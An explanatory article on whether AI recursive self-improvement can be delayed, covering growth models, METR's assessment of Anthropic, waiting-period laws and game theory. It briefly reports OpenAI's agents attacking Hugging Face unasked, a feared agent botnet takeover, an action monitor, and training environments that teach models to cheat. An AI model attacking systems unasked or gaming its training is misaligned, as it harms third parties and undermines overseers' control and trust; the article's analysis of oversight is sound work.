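# Can recursive self-improvement in AI be delayed, and does game theory settle how AI should be developed?

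## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would it mean to delay it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve the design or training of their successors, which then do the same. AI companies already use their current models to help build the next ones, and several expect people to do less and less of that work. Some researchers and executives want to slow the process before it can run without people.

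In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained the word "recursive" using family trees. To list your ancestors, you ask who your parents are, then ask the same about them, and so on. In RSI, people ask an AI system to create a better one, then ask that "child" to create its own. Zittrain noted that someone has to decide what "better" means, and that each new system might take over refining the definition. After a few generations, the systems could look quite unlike the first one. He thought this also illustrates how hard it is to start the process.

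### From Good's argument to Anthropic's definition

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

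The case for haste and the worry behind delay both go back to Good's paper, but later quotations often leave out this context. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Even if a machine can design better machines, an "explosion" follows only with a further premise. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the version that the philosopher David Chalmers gave in 2010, the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's premises alone don't settle whether ability keeps growing rapidly or levels off. If every generation is 50 percent better at design than the one before,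 ten generations multiply the starting ability by about 58. If the gain halves each time (50 percent, then 25, then 12.5), ability never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level, however many generations follow.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and its meaning has shifted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used it in 2007 for a "seed AI", a single program able to understand and modify itself. Current discussion is mostly about a laboratory in which AI systems do the research that leads to the next model. *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark has since separated this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which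 AI makes the laboratories work faster and the gains compound.

Mint reports that some other companies count any contribution by AI to the improvement of a model as RSI. By that definition, RSI began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the paper that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists other weak forms, such as models that revise their own outputs or train on data they have generated. It seems best to distinguish RSI, the general process with any level of human involvement, from full RSI, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. Most proposals for delay target full RSI.

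### The degrees in between

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, and AI can do varying amounts of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written after a July 2025 workshop of researchers and policy experts, arranges the tasks in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them, and strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks, or standard tests, for the top two levels, so outsiders may see little sign of progress there until shortly before full automation.

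At the lowest level, AI writes code for researchers. A person decides what a program should do, a model writes it, and the person checks the result. This is now routine. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

A further degree is AI that runs experiments under direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had reached this point with an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This degree has no sharp upper limit. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which Claude-powered agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably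 supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, but people still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

At the highest degree, AI sets the research agenda by choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This would still fall short of full RSI, because OpenAI says it wants the system to work under human supervision.

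Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried to quantify such judgements by rating more than sixty AI R&D tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5. At level 5, an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Anthropic applied the scale to its own research and found that, in August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and no measured area was at level 5 (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). In October, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, so undisclosed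 systems may differ.

It is uncertain whether AI will reach the highest degree, and the evidence on its research judgement is limited and mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had started on what proved to be a detour, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Its best model in April 2026 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model in November 2025. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, knowing how each session had ended. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

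*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is much more sceptical and cites a harder test. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. These findings are compatible, because choosing a good next step in a project that someone else has framed is a smaller achievement than choosing the project, and only the larger achievement would remove people from the process.

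### What counts as a delay

People who want to delay full RSI fear that humans would lose control of research they no longer do or understand, and that faster progress would leave too little time for safety research and for institutions to respond. Others object that a delay would postpone large benefits, including AI systems that could do safety research, and that rivals who didn't delay would take the lead.

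Proposals to delay recursive self-improvement include slowing, pausing and banning work on it. Slowing means the work continues at a lower rate, for instance with less compute (the amount of computation, and the chips that supply it) or with compulsory checks between stages. A pause stops some defined work with the intention to resume it. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. A ban stops the work with no planned end, although the people who impose it may later repeal it.

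Developers can also make the work safer without slowing it down. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its most-used internal platform, and according to Raj, an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, usually within seconds. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. This safeguard may well be worth having, but a check that takes seconds will hardly change the year full RSI arrives.

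The delay a measure causes is the time between when full RSI would have arrived without it and when it arrives with it. If a treaty moves the date from 2029 to 2031, the delay is two years, even if research never stopped. A six-month pause might delay full RSI by only two months, because researchers can save up ideas and companies can keep buying chips during the pause, then use them to catch up. Nobody can observe when full RSI would have arrived without the measure, so every claim about the length of a delay is an estimate. Both dates refer to the first arrival anywhere, so if one company stops and its closest rival does not, the rival takes the lead and the date may hardly change.

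OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows why a pause in training may not delay AI progress by the same amount. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused for two weeks reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, while some other research continued. On August 7 it placed tighter restrictions on work on Astra, its most advanced model. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. Much of that computing power was moved to other models, where its use for reinforcement learning rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. The restrictions may still have caused some delay, since experiments on weaker models may contribute less to the next generation, but the length or severity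 of a restriction is a poor guide to how much delay it causes.

### Players, payoffs and two games

How much a company or country gains by holding back depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A game has players, each with a set of choices, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. The payoff is a number for how good that outcome is for the player, taking in everything the player cares about. In the simplest case two players choose at the same moment, and each can cooperate or defect. A player then faces four possible payoffs: T for defecting alone, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating alone. (The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker.)

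Two friends agree, before ordering, to split a restaurant bill equally. The modest dish costs £10 and is worth £15 to either of them. The expensive dish costs £30 and is worth £28. If both order the modest dish, each pays £10 for a dish worth £15, a payoff of £5. If only one orders the expensive dish, the bill is £40 and each pays £20, so the one who ordered it has a payoff of £8 and the other has −£5. If both order the expensive dish, each pays £30 for a dish worth £28, a payoff of −£2.

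Each friend gains £13 of enjoyment by switching to the expensive dish but pays only £10 more, whatever the other friend orders. Ordering it is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for a player whatever the others do. So both friends order it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. A game with this ranking, T, R, P, S from best to worst, is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Both friends ordering the expensive dish is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and this one is bad for both friends. A promise to order modestly changes nothing if these payoffs are all that matter, because each friend still gains by breaking it. With separate bills, the modest dish would be worth 5 and the expensive one −2 regardless of what the other friend ate, so neither would have a reason to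 defect.

In another case, a fallen tree blocks a lane that two neighbours share, and moving it takes both of them. Either could pick blackberries instead, and would get more if the other didn't pick too. Clearing the lane together is worth 10 to each, picking alone 6, picking together 4, and trying to move the tree alone 0. The ranking is now R, T, P, S, which makes the game a Stag Hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together.

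| Payoff | What the player and the other do | Shared bill | Fallen tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The player defects, the other cooperates | 8 | 6 |
| R | Both cooperate | 5 | 10 |
| P | Both defect | −2 | 4 |
| S | The player cooperates, the other defects | −5 | 0 |

Neither neighbour has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria in which both make the same choice, one with both at the tree and one with both at the bushes. Each neighbour's better choice depends on the probability *p* that the other will go to the tree. Going to the tree is worth 10*p* on average, and picking berries is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so the tree is the better choice when *p* is above one half. For any Stag Hunt the threshold is (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)], so cooperation needs less trust when the joint prize is large or the loss from being let down is small. A telephone call might be enough to get both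 neighbours to the tree, since neither wants to break a promise that the other will keep.

Which game describes AI development is an open question, and Anthropic's statements support two different answers. The company expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous".

Two questions remain. Can companies, laws or treaties delay full RSI, for how long, and to what benefit? And does game theory show that developers and governments have to race? If racing is every player's best choice whatever the others do, voluntary delay fails, and only a change in the payoffs could produce a delay. If the players would rather hold back as long as the others do, delay depends on whether they can give one another good enough reason to believe that they will hold back.

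## What drives recursive self-improvement, and where can it be slowed?

To make a better AI model, a company needs researchers to think of improvements, compute to test them, more compute to train the model, and time for every step. The researchers may be people or AI systems, and the process becomes recursive when a finished model helps develop the next one. Anyone who wants to slow it has to reduce the number of researchers or the amount of compute, make a step take longer, or limit how much finished models contribute to the research.

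Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The other 90 percent went to experiments and to training that didn't feed directly into a public product. A law that limited only the largest training runs would leave most of this R&D compute unrestricted.

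### A growth model of AI research

The economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces growth in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A stand for the quality of the software, measured by how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. If A doubles, half the compute is enough. Let E stand for research effort. Then, with k as a constant,

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

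The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much the growth rate rises with extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and A quadruples, the same effort produces half the previous growth rate.

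As long as people do the research, steady progress takes ever more of them. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI can change it, because better software supplies more effort. Suppose AI does all the research. A company can then run more AI researchers if it has more compute (C) or if its software uses the compute more efficiently (A), so E equals C times A, and the equation becomes

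growth rate of A = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Good's premises leave open whether progress accelerates or slows, which depends on the ratio λ/β. If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates even if the company buys no more chips, but if λ is smaller than β, progress slows even if nobody delays it.

The model also shows how much a compute limit could delay progress. Suppose AI does all the research and, with constant compute, the software would reach some dangerous level in 24 months. If a government halves the compute at the start and λ is 0.6, the growth rate at every level of A falls to 0.5^0.6, or 66 percent, of what it would have been. Reaching the dangerous level then takes about 36 months, a delay of roughly a year.

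| λ | Growth rate after compute is halved | Months to make 24 months' progress | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 29.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 66% | 36.4 | 12.4 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 48 | 24 |

These figures do not depend on β. β affects how long the original progress takes, but halving compute lengthens that time by the same proportion whatever its value.

Compute is growing, though. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or doubles about every seven months. If the government halves a company's compute once and then lets it grow at that rate, the company's compute stays seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay therefore can't exceed seven months, and with λ at 0.6 and 24 months to go, it is about five and a half. For a much longer delay, a limit has to slow the growth of compute.

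In the simplest version of the model, however, a system's ability depends on software quality multiplied by training compute, so better software can make up for missing chips. Estimates vary, but a common one is that software quality triples each year. At that rate, researchers would make up for a halving of training compute in less than eight months.

This leak may be smaller than it looks. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software progress depends on scale. For pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they estimate progress of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing in that case, ability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. A cap on training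 compute would then limit progress much more than the simple model implies.

### How large is the return to research?

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If A has been growing at a steady rate, then rising effort E must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been tripling each year, which puts the ratio at 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

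Small changes in the inputs can move the ratio above or below 1. The paper lists other published estimates of software progress. If effort triples each year, the ratio is about 0.8 when A grows 2.5-fold (the frontier figure from Gundlach and colleagues), 1.1 when A grows 3.5-fold, and 2.1 when A grows tenfold, a recent estimate that covers all stages of training. Basing a forecast on any of these would be unwise.

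The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain, because companies have begun to buy large amounts of AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. If total effort now grows much faster than threefold a year and software progress doesn't speed up to match, the return to research is lower than the older figures suggest.

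The return can also change over time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. Such an agent can produce a burst of progress that ends once the easier improvements have been made. The longer paper gives another reason to expect bursts. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on that step can save at most another 0.5 units. Progress resumes only if AI also gets better at the other step.

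### Is compute for experiments a bottleneck?

In the model so far, effort is a single quantity, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Imagine a company whose chips can run 1,000 experiments a month and whose researchers already propose 1,000 good ones. Ten times as many AI researchers would mostly lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run. But the extra researchers would still speed up progress if they could choose experiments more cleverly or learn as much from smaller ones. Economists would call labour and compute complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

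In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, used a formula with the two inputs, compute and labour, to ask whether automated research would cause explosive progress in software. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu took a similar approach that year and tried to estimate from changes in relative prices how easily companies can replace compute with labour. Cunningham and colleagues call those findings inconclusive. They also doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones and on how much extra intelligence helps research. It is also unclear whether useful experiments have to grow as frontier models do. If they do, tests on small models won't get around a shortage of chips.

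In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Whitfill argued that the debate needs experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see which mattered more, although this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be weak evidence, but very little other evidence exists.

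The more easily AI labour can stand in for compute, the stronger the self-improvement loop is and the less a limit on compute slows it. A limit would work better if experiments are a bottleneck, but the loop would then be weaker on its own and delay less urgent.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best evidence on the loop's present strength comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

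The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may differ from Anthropic's because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Drawing also on the interviews and internal data, METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving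 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. It may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated improvements in real-world use.

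METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called that share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had earlier considered AI-driven research one of the less likely explanations for a jump in 2026. One alternative was that Anthropic had built a much larger model, Mythos, which brought forward progress in a way the company couldn't keep repeating. METR's finding on compute counts against that explanation for the year as a whole, though METR agreed that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

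The 80 percent figure gives a rough idea of what a ban on using AI for research would do today. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the company would move at about 1.2 times its old pace, a little over a third slower than it does now. The slowdown from a ban should grow as AI does more of the work.

Employees' estimates are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these informal polls little weight. Anthropic had reported a similar survey in April, in which the answer was about four times, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the question had been worded and how long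 people had spent answering it. Before Mythos came out, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times. Even if engineers estimated their own productivity accurately, the company's overall speed-up could be different, since faster coding doesn't shorten a training run or add chips for experiments.

### What Anthropic withheld

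METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment. The finding bears directly on the dispute about experiments, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As METR acknowledged, the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

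Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Anyone who wants delay has reason to share the concern about helping other developers, because a rival that copies a method gains software quality without doing the research. But secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, and readers cannot tell how much of the redaction each motive explains.

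Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic said in public with what it told METR. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference is tiny, but crossing thresholds of this kind has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

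### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

A company can double its pace without setting off an explosion. In an explosion, the feedback would keep accelerating progress even if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". In their model, it happens when the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1. The second is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when software improves.

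They take the third number, about 6.5, from the relationship between compute and the ECI. So the condition is met if one more point on the ECI raises research effort by at least 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

To see how near that is, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's April survey suggested, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. That falls short of 15 percent, even though it rests on a fourfold figure that the paper considers very likely an overestimate.

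These numbers fit the simpler model. When AI does all the research, a 1 percent improvement in software increases research effort by 1 percent. On the paper's figures, the increase is now at most 0.56 percent. Feedback of that size still matters, because if each gain in the pace of research produces another half as large, the total approaches twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if its outside inputs stopped growing.

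The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the return per point has probably risen since. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also allowed for a narrow one, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and other tasks with checkable answers, but not at most other work. Revenue could add to either kind of acceleration, because more capable models earn more money to spend on chips and data.

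By Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That seems possible, but the index is weak evidence for a date, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and the work that humans still do may be the hardest to automate. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

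### Where the loop can be slowed

In the model, limiting research compute is the most effective way to slow recursive self-improvement, because it restricts both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they can run. A limit is less effective if a company can buy more chips elsewhere or move the work to another model, as OpenAI did in August. Switching models would not get around a limit on total research compute, but keeping that total down as the number of chips grows would require an agreement between countries. Capping only training runs would be less effective still, because it would leave most research compute unrestricted and software could keep improving.

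Restricting the use of new models for AI research would target the feedback directly. One option is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to improve later ones. On the rough arithmetic above, even a complete ban on AI assistance would slow Anthropic by only about a third at present. A waiting period would have a smaller effect because researchers could keep using older models. Limits on hiring would have less effect as AI takes over more of the work.

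Another way to slow recursive self-improvement is to lengthen the time between model generations. Suppose each generation is 50 percent better at research than the last and takes three months. Four generations in a year multiply research ability by about 5. If compulsory checks add three months to each generation, only two fit in a year, and they multiply it by 2.25. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so checks lasting months would be a large change. As with a pause, though, researchers could save up ideas during the checks, and each new model might then be a bigger step.

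Pressure on AI companies' funding and data-centre construction takes longer to work. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They argue that even small obstacles to selling models would reduce the revenue that pays for later chips. These obstacles can delay progress that depends on growing compute, but they do little to slow a self-improvement loop that could accelerate on the chips a company already has.

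To tell whether any such measure had worked, a regulator would need data that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The regulator would see changes in spending first, and could use company-wide totals to check whether restricted work had merely moved. Changes in capability would take much longer to detect. METR's interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 after a year of faster progress, so a measure that reduced the pace by a fifth could easily go unnoticed. The regulator would also have to count unreleased models and those of other developers.

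## Would waiting periods, legal limits or company pauses delay it?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to slow recursive self-improvement by restricting how companies use new models. His central proposal is a compulsory waiting period before companies may use a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

Amodei built up to it in two essays. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned with human intentions, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

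He had seen little sense in pausing in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the essay's three steps, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Another step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the American government would have to grant an antitrust exemption before competitors could discuss such an agreement. The remaining step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

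On November 30 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
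- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- A waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.
- Companies could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely.

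### The arithmetic of waiting

Amodei suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. During that time, it won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security staff may use the model. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer.

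Suppose a company builds six generations of models. The first takes 120 days, and each new model doubles the speed of research, so the next five take 60, 30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 days. All six take about 236 days. If the company stops its research for 14 days after each model, the total rises to about 320 days. If it stops for 90 days each time, the total is about 776. This example is simplified, since real training runs could hardly shrink this far without many more chips.

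A fixed waiting period slows development most when each generation of models takes little time to build. If the first generation takes 120 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a 90-day wait after each model makes the first generation 1.75 times as long and the sixth 25 times as long. Without the wait, the total would never reach 240 days, however many generations there were. With it, the company can't complete more than four generations a year, no matter how good its models become. The wait therefore has its largest effect when people would otherwise have the least time to notice a problem.

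Research wouldn't stop, however, because Amodei's rule restricts only the new model and the company could keep using its older ones. In the example, the previous model works half as fast as the new one, so a 14-day wait after the first generation delays the company by only 7 days. The table shows the results if the company always uses the best model the rule allows. Each total runs to the day when the company may use its sixth model for research.

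| Wait after each model | Total if research stops | Total if older models carry on | Delay if older models carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 236 days | 236 days | 0 days |
| 14 days | 320 days | 282 days | 46 days |
| 60 days | 596 days | 405 days | 169 days |
| 90 days | 776 days | 472 days | 236 days |
| 180 days | 1,316 days | 645 days | 409 days |

Using older models shortens the delay and also lets progress keep accelerating. With a 90-day wait, each speed-up arrives 90 days late, and the six generations take 120, 105, 60, 45, 30 and 22.5 days to build. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In this example, a 90-day wait adds about eight months, and adding a year would require a wait of about five months.

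The delay today would be smaller, because each model is only a little better at research than the one before. If Anthropic's April survey were right that its best model made researchers four times as productive, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would add about 9 percent to their productivity. For a model one point better, a 14-day wait would then delay research by about one day, and a 90-day wait by about a week. For a model five points better, the same waits would delay it by about five days and a month. These figures are likely too high, since the survey probably overstated the gain.

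Delay is only part of the purpose. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. Because safety work is exempt, the only research the company's best model does for a while is safety research. This could be useful. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh notes that its own models found many of the issues.

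### Which models must wait, and for which work?

AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and nobody proposes to ban that. Full recursive self-improvement is at the other extreme. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion, but a law needs a distinction that inspectors can check.

A waiting period avoids part of this problem. The inspector only needs to know when training ended and what the company has used the model for since, and doesn't have to judge how much of the research AI leads or whether people still understand it. But the rule still depends on two definitions, and a company could exploit either.

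Amodei's wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the law counted five points on some index as significant, a company could train a model four points better, use it at once to build a second model four points better still, and never have to wait. Congress could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed its wait. The second model would then be eight points ahead and would have to wait.

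The law would also need a scale for measuring a model's capability. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. But perplexity mainly captures what a model learned in pretraining, so it could miss large gains in research ability from reinforcement learning.

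Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up research. This is closer to what people worry about, but METR's wide range for Anthropic shows how hard it is to measure. Anthropic has such a threshold. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said, some weeks before the November essay, that it now meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company responded with a 14-day wait, which suggests that a threshold's strength depends on the action attached to it.

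The exemption for safety research is the other weak point. Anthropic's list of safety measures includes cleaning up its reinforcement learning environments. Faulty environments can teach a model to cheat, so fixing them is safety work, but it may also produce a more capable model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Amodei says an evaluator could judge this, but the post finds no commitment to log which jobs used the new model or to publish the log.

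### Rules that work differently

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, has proposed a rule that the leading laboratory may not use its top model for frontier research, but everyone else may use theirs. A laboratory that takes the lead could still sell its model but couldn't use it to pull further ahead.

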